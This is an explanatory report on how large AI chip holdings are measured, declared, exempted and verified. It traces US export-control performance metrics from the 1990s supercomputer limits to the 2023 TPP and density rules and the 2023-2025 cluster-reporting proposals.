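# AI chip stockpiles and reporting thresholds: how large holdings are defined, declared, exempted and verified

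## Accelerator chips, holdings and reporting thresholds

An AI accelerator chip is a processor designed to do the many simultaneous calculations that artificial intelligence (AI) requires. A common example is the H100, which the US company NVIDIA sells to data centres. Developers train large AI models on thousands of these chips for weeks or months, then need more chips to run the models for users. Because the supply of chips limits who can do this work, governments and researchers have proposed rules that would identify who holds large numbers of them.

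Many of these rules depend on a reporting threshold, a quantity above which an owner or supplier must report to an authority. The rule's writers must decide what to count. A holding is all the chips an owner has, whether running, in storage or in transit. A stockpile is a large holding built up ahead of need or kept out of use. A cluster is a group of chips networked so they can work on one task. A threshold for clusters will not cover chips still boxed in a company's warehouse.

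*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for regulating hardware instead of data or algorithms. Training runs need large sites that draw a lot of power, export controls can keep advanced chips away from a buyer, and regulators can quantify computing power. Settling on a number is harder than it sounds because "computing power" can refer to several different quantities.

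### One chip, many uses

A neural network stores what it has learned as large tables of numbers, and training or running it consists mostly of multiplying such tables together. Each entry in the result comes from a series of multiplications and additions that does not depend on the other entries. A chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can therefore calculate many entries at once, which makes it much faster at this work than a general-purpose processor with a few powerful cores.

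The same hardware suits many other problems. NVIDIA advertises the H100 for language models, genome sequencing, protein alignment, data analytics and scientific computing. A hospital could use H100s to analyse scans, a university to simulate molecules, an AI company to train a chatbot and an army to sort satellite images. Accelerator chips are therefore dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses, and an owner can switch between these by changing only the software.

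A count of chips does not show what they are used for. Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Network traffic and processor load can help identify the use if the operator cooperates, but only when the chips are running, so they provide no information about stored chips.

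### Capacity held, computation done and capacity rented

In AI policy writing, "compute" can mean the hardware or the amount of calculation it performs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, distinguishes the two by their units. FLOP (floating-point operations) is the number of arithmetic operations performed, and FLOP/s is the rate at which chips can perform them. The article likens computation done to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

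The two are connected by a simple relation:

computation done (FLOP) = capacity (FLOP/s) × time (seconds) × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak capacity that the chips achieve in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) calculates compute as C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L is the duration, H is the peak performance of each chip and U is the utilisation.

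Take 1,000 H100s. The Commission puts the peak of one H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, or about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is the rate for 16-bit numbers. The capacity of the whole group is then about 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation the chips complete

1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the owner leaves the same chips in their boxes for those ninety days, the chips do no computation, but the owner's capacity is unchanged.

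An authority that knows which chips an owner holds, and how many, can calculate the most computation those chips could do in a given period, but not how much they have done. Even at 100% utilisation, 1,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers cannot complete more than about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days. This limit covers only the chips counted, so an owner who rents more capacity elsewhere can exceed it.

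Total computation alone is not enough to work out how many chips a developer used, because the number also depends on how long they ran. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at the Commission's assumed 50% utilisation. A developer could have reached that total with 1,000 chips in about fifteen days, or with about 170 chips in ninety days.

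When chips are rented out, the size of a holding depends on whether a rule counts ownership or use. Suppose a cloud company owns 10,000 H100s and rents 8,000 of them to customers. An ownership rule would attribute all 10,000 to the company, although the customers decide what most of the chips do. A use rule would attribute 2,000 to the company and 8,000 to its customers. If the company had to report the chips it owns and customers had to report the chips they rent, an authority that added up the reports would count 8,000 chips twice. Customers can also rent part of a chip, since a single H100 can be partitioned into as many as seven instances.

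According to Ansari, cloud companies already log hardware types, chip-hours and power draw for billing and fraud detection. Each company sees only its own customers, so a customer who uses three providers appears as three smaller customers unless somebody combines the records. The logs also don't cover chips that an organisation runs on its own premises.

### Measuring a chip and adding up a holding

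The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). Its October 2023 rule defines TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Datasheet figures normally include that factor, so multiplying them by the bit length gives TPP.

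NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA (2024) explains in an earlier datasheet that such figures assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern, and that they fall by half without it. BIS uses the value without sparsity, about 990 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16).

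| H100 (SXM version) | Listed peak, trillion operations/s | Without sparsity | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | about 15,800 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | about 990 | 16 | about 15,800 |
| 64-bit (tensor cores) | 67 | 67 | 64 | about 4,300 |

If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, BIS uses the highest value. Because TPP is multiplied by bit length, an H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, although it performs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits. For FLOP, however, the European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the 1,000 chips in the example would log about 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^24 if they ran at the same utilisation with 8-bit numbers. When developers change number formats, the same chips can therefore count for more or less against a FLOP limit while counting the same against a TPP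 limit.

The measure for a group of chips is aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of every chip counted. US regulations, as published by CustomsMobile, already direct applicants for AI chip export licences to add up the TPP of each integrated circuit and enter the total on the form. The 1,000 H100s in the example have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

Researchers more often use H100-equivalents, which express computing capacity as a number of H100 chips. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second for the A100, the NVIDIA generation before the H100, so 10,000 A100s equal roughly 3,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts.

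Both measures reflect only a chip's arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's H100 NVL has more and faster memory than the SXM version in the table but about 16% less peak arithmetic speed, so it counts as 0.84 of an H100 even for a job limited by memory. Aggregate TPP also leaves out networking. A thousand chips have the same total whether they are in one cluster or spread across a hundred offices, though only the cluster is well suited to training a large model.

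### Why laws on trained models do not reveal stored chips

Some of the best-known numerical thresholds in AI law apply to models. In the European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, similarly defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would need about 3,250 H100s, running at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, to pass the European threshold in ninety days.

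Idle and stored chips add nothing to such a total, so a company could hold 100,000 H100s in a warehouse and have no duty under either threshold. Chips that run finished models are not counted either, although *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that running a widely used model can take several orders of magnitude more computation than training it. The Commission's guidelines exclude other uses of chips, including safety testing and exploratory research that produces only knowledge.

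A developer can even comply without mentioning hardware, because the Commission accepts an estimate of training compute based on the model's design. For many language models, this estimate is six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text used in training). A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This figure does not show how many chips the developer used, who owned them or where they were. The Commission also allows a 30% margin of error, which is reasonable for sorting models into categories but would be a large error in a chip inventory.

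All of this is consistent with what the laws' drafters intended. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends a training threshold as a first filter that picks out potentially dangerous models for closer scrutiny and spares small companies and academic researchers. But a training threshold is a poor substitute for a record of holdings, and developers supply the underlying figures themselves. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical means of checking those figures.

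### Four ways a holding can fall outside a threshold

A threshold for chips would address the gap directly, but it would still miss some holdings because they are too small to meet it, divided among owners or sites, made up of unlisted types of chip, or exempt.

Regulators can apply a threshold to each chip or to an owner's total holdings. A per-chip threshold exempts weaker chips, however many someone owns. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the 2023 US changes as a response to buyers who could match one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A threshold for total holdings deals with that problem and exempts smaller owners, which is usually the intention. But a fixed threshold becomes more permissive over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of the training budget every nine months, so an owner just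 below the threshold can do more each year with the same chips.

How a holding is divided matters because chips are counted per owner, site, cluster or customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, in its text of February 2025, allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single final recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Two recipients could have received about 3,400 between them, and whether those chips counted as one holding or two would depend on how the recipients were related. The same problem arises with rules that count by site when a company spreads its chips over many buildings, which it may do for ordinary reasons such as the local supply of electricity.

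Rules can also set a boundary by listing the types of chip they cover. The 2023 BIS rule covers a wide range of processors, from graphics chips to custom circuits, but excludes those with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, including some powerful gaming chips. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise confine their analysis to AI accelerators, and leave open whether consumer graphics chips could be used for the kinds of training that a treaty might forbid. A short list keeps the number of reports manageable, but it relies on a judgement about which chips matter, and changes in training methods can make that judgement out of date.

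An exempt holding is one that would fall under the rule if its owner or purpose were different. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion, for models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (online edition, artificialintelligenceact.eu). An equivalent clause for chips could remove a very large cluster from the count, because the size of a holding would not affect whether its owner qualifies.

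A holding that falls outside a threshold in any of these ways is lawful, while an undeclared holding consists of chips that the owner should have reported but did not. The two look alike from the outside, so an inspector who finds a hall of unrecorded chips has to establish who owns them, what type they are, what other chips the owner has and which exemptions apply before calling it a violation.

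## How export controls measured computers and chips, 1990s to 2023

In the 1990s, before AI chips existed, the United States limited exports of supercomputers, which can help design weapons. Officials needed a number to separate the most sensitive machines from ordinary ones, and they adopted new formulas for calculating it in 2006, 2022 and 2023. Throughout this period, the main limits applied to individual computers or chips, so a buyer could build up a large total from items that each fell below the limit.

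### Supercomputers under the MTOPS limits

In the 1990s, export controls measured computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains that a higher MTOPS figure meant greater raw performance but did not show how well a machine would run a given application.

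From January 1996, the limit depended on the destination. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes four tiers of countries. Exporters needed no licence for Tier 1, which was mainly Western Europe and Japan. For Tier 2, which included much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, they needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. For these, exporters needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS if the user was civilian, and from 2,000 MTOPS if the user might be military. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially no computers in this class.

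In November 1997 Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998 to add a reporting duty for computers below the civilian licensing limit. The duty, set out in a note to *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, applied to any "digital computer" above 2,000 MTOPS, so the unit of control was the machine. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, implemented the act through *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998).

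An exporter sending a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country now had to file a notice first, on the form used for licence applications. The bureau had 24 hours to pass it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of them objected in writing, the notice became a licence application. If none objected within ten days, the exporter could ship on the eleventh. The reviewing agencies could not pause the ten-day period to ask for more information.

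The seller had to send the bureau a second report within 30 days of export, giving the end user's name and address, the quantity, and the model or serial numbers. This requirement covered every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to Tier 3, including those that had needed a licence. The bureau estimated that a notice would take 52.5 minutes to prepare and a post-shipment report 15 minutes. Both requirements also applied to parts that the exporter knew would raise a previously exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS.

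The government therefore had a record of individual machines and their first recipients, but the rule did not require anyone to total what each recipient had received. Licences usually specified where a computer had to stay and how its owner could use it, and US officials were supposed to visit to check compliance. By January 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), more than 700 of these visits in China were still outstanding, because the Chinese government decided when they could take place.

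GAO counted seven revisions to the limits between 1993 and January 2002. Together they raised the licensing threshold nearly a thousandfold.

| Date | Licence needed for Tier 3 above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian users); 2,000 (military users) |
| Before August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian users) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS (all users) |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

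The Tier 2 limit also rose, to 33,000 MTOPS in March 2000 under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and to 45,000 that autumn under another Bureau rule with the same title. In 2001 the government merged Tiers 1 and 2 and ended the hardware limit for Tier 2.

In August 2000, officials expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the Tier 3 limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The threshold for advance notice was also due to rise to 28,000, which would have eliminated the range in which exporters had to give notice but did not need a licence. When a threshold rises with the best mass-market computers, sellers are spared a lot of paperwork, but authorities learn less and less about who owns which machines.

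### Linking smaller computers

By 2000, a per-machine limit could no longer keep buyers from obtaining a powerful computer, because they could build one by connecting smaller machines. GAO reported that engineers had connected readily available computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new Tier 3 limit. Commerce's technical advisory committee had reported this in May 1999, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed it in February 2000. One of the clusters pictured in GAO's report was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

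A computer with four of the newest processors was expected to reach about 24,000 MTOPS, so it needed no licence, even though three such computers added up to 72,000. GAO concluded that the system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines. It also concluded that none of the three replacement measures under study at Commerce would solve the problem, since a better formula would still have scored computers one by one.

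The law also did not require anyone to assess total computer exports. Congress had ordered an assessment of the cumulative effect of licensed exports, but GAO pointed out that the assessment did not have to include unlicensed computers, the ones buyers could cluster.

Officials disagreed about how much clustering mattered. The State Department told GAO in 2002 that clusters meant the government could no longer control high performance computers effectively. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had found that clusters were not comparable in capability to stand-alone machines. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory said that people in countries such as China and India knew how to build clusters, but that clusters were harder to run than to build because, without a vendor's software, operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO argued in 2002 that a higher limit would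 let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to assemble.

These positions can be reconciled. A cluster's total MTOPS was an upper limit on its performance, and the useful fraction depended on the network, the software and the problem. But an inefficient cluster could still be useful. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency concluded in 2001 that computers with an *effective* performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. A 70,000-MTOPS cluster would reach that level at about 14% efficiency.

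### The 2006 formula

Government and industry experts had also lost confidence in MTOPS for ranking individual machines. They told GAO in 2000 that the figure depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate and left out the time needed to fetch data from memory and the way processors were connected. Two machines with the same score could differ twofold in actual performance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop here is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed to the change in December 2005. The formula counts only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers and weights it by type of processor:

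APP = 0.9 × (teraflops from vector processors) + 0.3 × (teraflops from other processors)

A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits many physics simulations. BIS considered vector machines more important to national security than systems built from mass-market processors, so it gave their performance a higher weight. The new licensing limit for Tier 3 was 0.75 WT, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 teraflops and a machine built from mass-market processors reached at 2.5.

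BIS named the growth of commodity clusters as one reason for the change, and said the level took account of Chinese clusters already on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. BIS had in effect stopped trying to control what buyers could assemble themselves. Since 1999, officials and outside experts had considered other measures, such as a count of processors and formulas that included memory or network speed. BIS rejected them because they were hard to define or required more proprietary data from manufacturers.

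In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the agencies had not documented how they arrived at 0.75 WT. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export to countries of concern, with extensive conditions on their use. Under the new limit, 28 of them could have been exported without a licence or conditions. The Defense Department replied that computers lasted three to six years and that many of those exported were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer no longer useful to the US government could still have military value to others.

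The APP formula, adopted in 2006, counts only 64-bit arithmetic. The previous formula also counted operations on shorter numbers, which BIS said overstated the scientific capability of cheap processors by as much as a factor of two. Leaving those operations out made sense for weapons simulation, but AI developers later came to rely on them. An H100 is about thirty times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones, so APP leaves out nearly all the performance that makes the chip valuable for AI.

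### Speed and bandwidth together, October 2022

The next set of controls again counted calculations on short numbers, and applied the test to the chip instead of the computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created two export classes, 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them. BIS wanted to restrict China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. Exporting either class to China required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

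A chip fell into 3A090 only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more, as the law firm Covington explained in *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). The bandwidth condition may have been meant to capture chips suited to training large models together, because such chips must constantly exchange results and a slow link slows the training.

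Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a manufacturer could take it out of the class by changing either one. NVIDIA's A100 narrowly met both, with a score of 4,992 and a link of 600 gigabytes per second. For the Chinese market, NVIDIA made the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a 400-gigabyte link. It also made a version of the H100 called the H800, reducing the link from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Neither the A800 nor the H800 was in 3A090, although the H800 scored more than three times the speed limit. A slower link makes a large cluster less efficient, but it matters little for work that fits on one chip or a few.

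A commenter told BIS that the rule did not define an "operation" for the speed test and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous.

4A090 covered general-purpose computers that contained even one chip controlled under 3A090. A commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian products that contained a single such chip. BIS refused, because exporters could then avoid the chip control by installing the chip in a larger product. A server with eight H100s was in the same class as a server with one, so the classification did not show how much computing power a shipment contained.

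### Total processing performance and density, October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced bit length times TOPS (trillions of operations per second) with total processing performance (TPP), whose formula defines what counts as an operation. BIS also dropped the bandwidth condition, which brought Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips under control on speed alone. In one reply to commenters, BIS said it was keeping the bandwidth parameter, but the revised text of 3A090 does not include it.

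BIS replaced it with performance density, which is the chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. That area includes the dies (individual pieces of silicon) made with the three-dimensional transistors used in advanced manufacturing. The revised class had an upper band, 3A090.a, and a lower band, 3A090.b, and a chip could qualify for each in two ways.

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
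|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Exporters could send chips in the lower band to China under a new licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, if they told BIS in advance and it did not object. The procedure resembled the 1998 notices.

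The density threshold addressed, at the scale of the chip, the problem that clustering had posed for computers. As Baker McKenzie explained, a buyer could match one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a manufacturer divided the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could put four of them on a board. But each would also have a quarter of the silicon, so its density would still be about 19, and 3A090.a would cover all four.

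A chip with that TPP would escape both bands only if its density were below 1.6, which would require more than 2,400 square millimetres of silicon, about three times the area of the H100's die. The density test makes avoidance expensive but not impossible. If the H100 were divided into ten chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,580, just below the 1,600 floor, and its density would no longer matter. The buyer would then have to connect ten chips instead of one.

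The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which is above the 4,800 threshold, so it falls under 3A090.a regardless of its performance density. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 19.4.

The H20, which NVIDIA released for China after the 2023 rule, has to be checked against all four tests. Its die is the same size, but much of its arithmetic capacity is switched off.

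1. Its 16-bit peak is 148 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. This is below 4,800, and the chip does not meet the first test for 3A090.a.
2. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The alternative test for 3A090.a requires 5.92.
3. The first test for 3A090.b starts at a TPP of 2,400. The H20 misses it by 32 points, a little over 1%.
4. The other test for 3A090.b accepts a TPP of 1,600 but requires a density of at least 3.2, and the H20 has 2.9.

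The chip was therefore outside 3A090 altogether. The same arithmetic performance on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have put it in the lower band. Density is calculated over all the silicon, including the parts that are switched off, so a large, partly disabled die has a low density.

| Chip | TPP | Link, gigabytes/s | In 3A090, October 2022 | Density | Class, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
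| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | yes | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no | 2.9 | outside |

The H20 kept the H100's 900-gigabyte-per-second link and had slightly faster memory. Both features matter a great deal when a chip runs a trained language model, because the chip spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. Total processing performance (TPP) and performance density do not measure link speed or memory speed. The US government did not require a licence for H20 sales to China until April 2025.

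### From one chip to a buyer's total

Ten thousand H20s have an aggregate TPP of about 23.7 million, the same as roughly 1,500 H100s. Under 3A090, an exporter could sell all of them to one Chinese company without a licence, but needed a licence to sell it a single H100. A chip's classification does not depend on how many the customer is buying, how many it already owns, or what it buys from other sellers. BIS gets some information about buyers from licence applications, but only about those buying controlled chips.

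When a commenter asked how 3A090 fitted with the older APP limit, then 29 WT, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip, while APP describes aggregate performance across several. APP still measured only what an exporter sold as a computer or component, so it did not cover machines that the buyer assembled afterwards.

One part of the October 2022 rule covered assembled systems. Exporters needed a licence for certain items that were otherwise less restricted if they were destined for a "supercomputer" in China. The export regulations define a supercomputer as a computing system with a maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers), or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit), within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand teraflops. The volume is about 1,180 cubic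 metres, or a space 80 feet square and 6.5 feet high.

The supercomputer rule is an early legal definition of an aggregate holding. It adds up the capacity of all the chips in a place, regardless of their class. About 1,500 H100s qualify, with a total of 100 petaflops in double precision. The H20 manages only about one teraflop in double precision, but it reaches 44 teraflops in single precision, so about 4,550 of them would also qualify. A chip outside 3A090 could therefore still need a licence because of where it was going.

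The volume limit determines what counts as one system. Without it, officials would have had to specify how closely computers must be connected before their capacities are added together, which is difficult when data centres have fast links to one another. A fixed volume is easier to apply but only roughly reflects how computers are connected. Forty thousand H20s spread evenly over ten separate halls would come to 176 petaflops per hall in single precision, and none of the halls would qualify. Chips in storage don't form a computing system, so a stockpile of any size would be outside the definition. BIS was nonetheless aware of stockpiling, and in 2023 it defended the quick start of the 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese users stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

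Exporters had to apply the definition, and computer operators did not have to declare anything. An exporter might know little about an operator's other equipment. One commenter pointed out that an installation below the threshold on the day of a sale might cross it later, when the operator added equipment from other suppliers, and that the signed end-use statement would then be out of date. The commenter warned that exporters might have to collect statements from every computer installation in China, whatever its size.

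The definition also depends on where the computer is. Another commenter observed that Chinese users could rent computing capacity in other countries, possibly including the United States, and so use a supercomputer without having one in China. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate such rentals.

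## The US plan to make owners report large clusters, 2023 to 2025

Export controls gave the US government some information about chips going abroad, but almost none about chips American companies bought and kept. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which required the owners of very large clusters to report them. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

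### What the order required

The order is in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results if they were developing "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks.

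The other duty, on hardware, covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but not the number of chips, their type or their suppliers. The order's wording is broader than Ansari's description of a duty on cloud providers. A bank, a university or a wealthy individual with a large enough cluster would also have had to report it.

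The Secretary of Commerce was to decide what counted as a large cluster, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, an interim definition with three conditions applied.

1. The machines had to be in a single data centre. The order defines 33 terms, but "datacenter" is not one of them, so it is unclear whether two buildings on one campus would count as one.
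2. Data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second had to connect the machines "transitively". This means that if machine A has a link to B and B has a link to C, then A and C count as connected. Without that word the definition would cover few real clusters, since machines in a large network mostly reach each other through intermediate equipment.
3. The cluster had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. Because this is a theoretical maximum, a cluster that was switched on but idle would count in full.

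The network condition was fairly easy to meet, because 100 gigabits per second is 12.5 gigabytes per second, one seventy-second of the speed of the H100's own link to neighbouring chips. The capacity condition was very hard to meet. An owner needed tens of thousands of H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second, whereas about 1,500 could meet the export rules' definition of a supercomputer.

### How many chips make 10^20

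One H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the threshold works out at

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips.

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,500 chips are enough. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that every 10,000 H100s need 10 megawatts, so the two sites would need roughly 100 and 50 megawatts.

The order did not specify which number format to use when calculating a cluster's speed. It defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, and defined an integer operation in much the same way, without mentioning bit length in either definition. It also did not mention sparsity, which doubles the speeds on NVIDIA's datasheets. An owner could therefore calculate several different speeds for the same cluster.

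| Way of counting | Peak of one H100, trillion operations/s | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 | about 101,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | about 25,300 |

BIS removed part of this uncertainty in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). It specified capacity "without sparsity" and added a note that each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. But it did not give a bit length, so the threshold could be either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s. The phrase "for training AI" does not settle which bit length applies, because it could refer to the format the owner actually uses to train models or the fastest format the chips could use for training.

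A company with 70,000 H100s in one cluster would not have to report it if capacity were measured at 16 bits (6.9 × 10^19 operations per second), but would have to if it were measured at 8 bits (1.4 × 10^20). The company would have to choose a reading, and would have an obvious reason to prefer 16 bits. Even among clusters clearly over the threshold, two owners with identical equipment could report capacities that differed by a factor of two. BIS could not convert one figure into the other unless it also asked which chips and number format each owner had used.

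BIS could have avoided most of this by using total processing performance (TPP), a measure it had adopted for export controls eleven months before it proposed the reporting rule. An H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, so a threshold of 1.6 billion in aggregate TPP would have come to about 101,000 H100s in either format.

*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) also questioned the level of the threshold. It was a comment on the rule from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. Chaudhry noted that a cluster at the threshold could complete 10^26 operations in 11 days, enough for a training run that had to be reported under the order. He suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate for clusters, since that is, to the nearest order of magnitude, the capacity needed to train such a model in one quarter. About 10,100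 H100s provide that capacity at 16-bit precision. Later treaty proposals set much lower limits.

Chaudhry's figures assume that the chips run at their theoretical peak. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the reporting threshold would need 29 days to train a reportable model. A developer with ninety days could train one on about 32,500 H100s, roughly a third of the threshold. The developer would have to report the training run, but the owner of an equally large cluster with no training plans would not have to report anything. One of BIS's stated aims was to find companies with the hardware to develop such models, and for that purpose the threshold was about three times too high.

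### The rule BIS proposed

BIS based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. The act lets the President collect information to study whether US industry can support that defence. An earlier order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

BIS argued that makers of military vehicles, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that more powerful models could improve their products. In its view, the government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models, planned to do so or had the necessary hardware, so that it could decide whether to stimulate development. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable, how well their developers protected them and what an adversary might do with similar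 ones. The reports were a form of industrial survey, and the proposed rule did not allow BIS to forbid a cluster or limit its size.

BIS had already sent one mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. A company that owned a large cluster but had no such plans would not have belonged in that group.

Under the proposed rule, the owner of a reportable cluster would have to email BIS by the 15th of April, July, October or January, listing its "applicable activities" and any planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the owner would have 30 days to answer. The owner would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to a request for clarification. An owner with nothing new to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters, and could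 then stop until something changed.

BIS narrowed the definition of a cluster in one way and widened it in another. It raised the network speed from over 100 to over 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude clusters with slower connections. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, which could bring in clusters spread over several sites. In the notice, BIS did not explain either change or say whether the speed referred to each link, each machine or each chip. A server with four 100-gigabit links would exceed the threshold if speed were measured per machine, but not if it were measured per link.

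A change of wording may have mattered more. The order covered anyone who acquired, developed or *possessed* a large cluster, while the proposed rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. An owner comes into possession of a cluster only once, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a company that had finished building its cluster before the rule took effect and planned no others. BIS still referred to companies that "possess" clusters in its explanation, so it may not have intended the difference.

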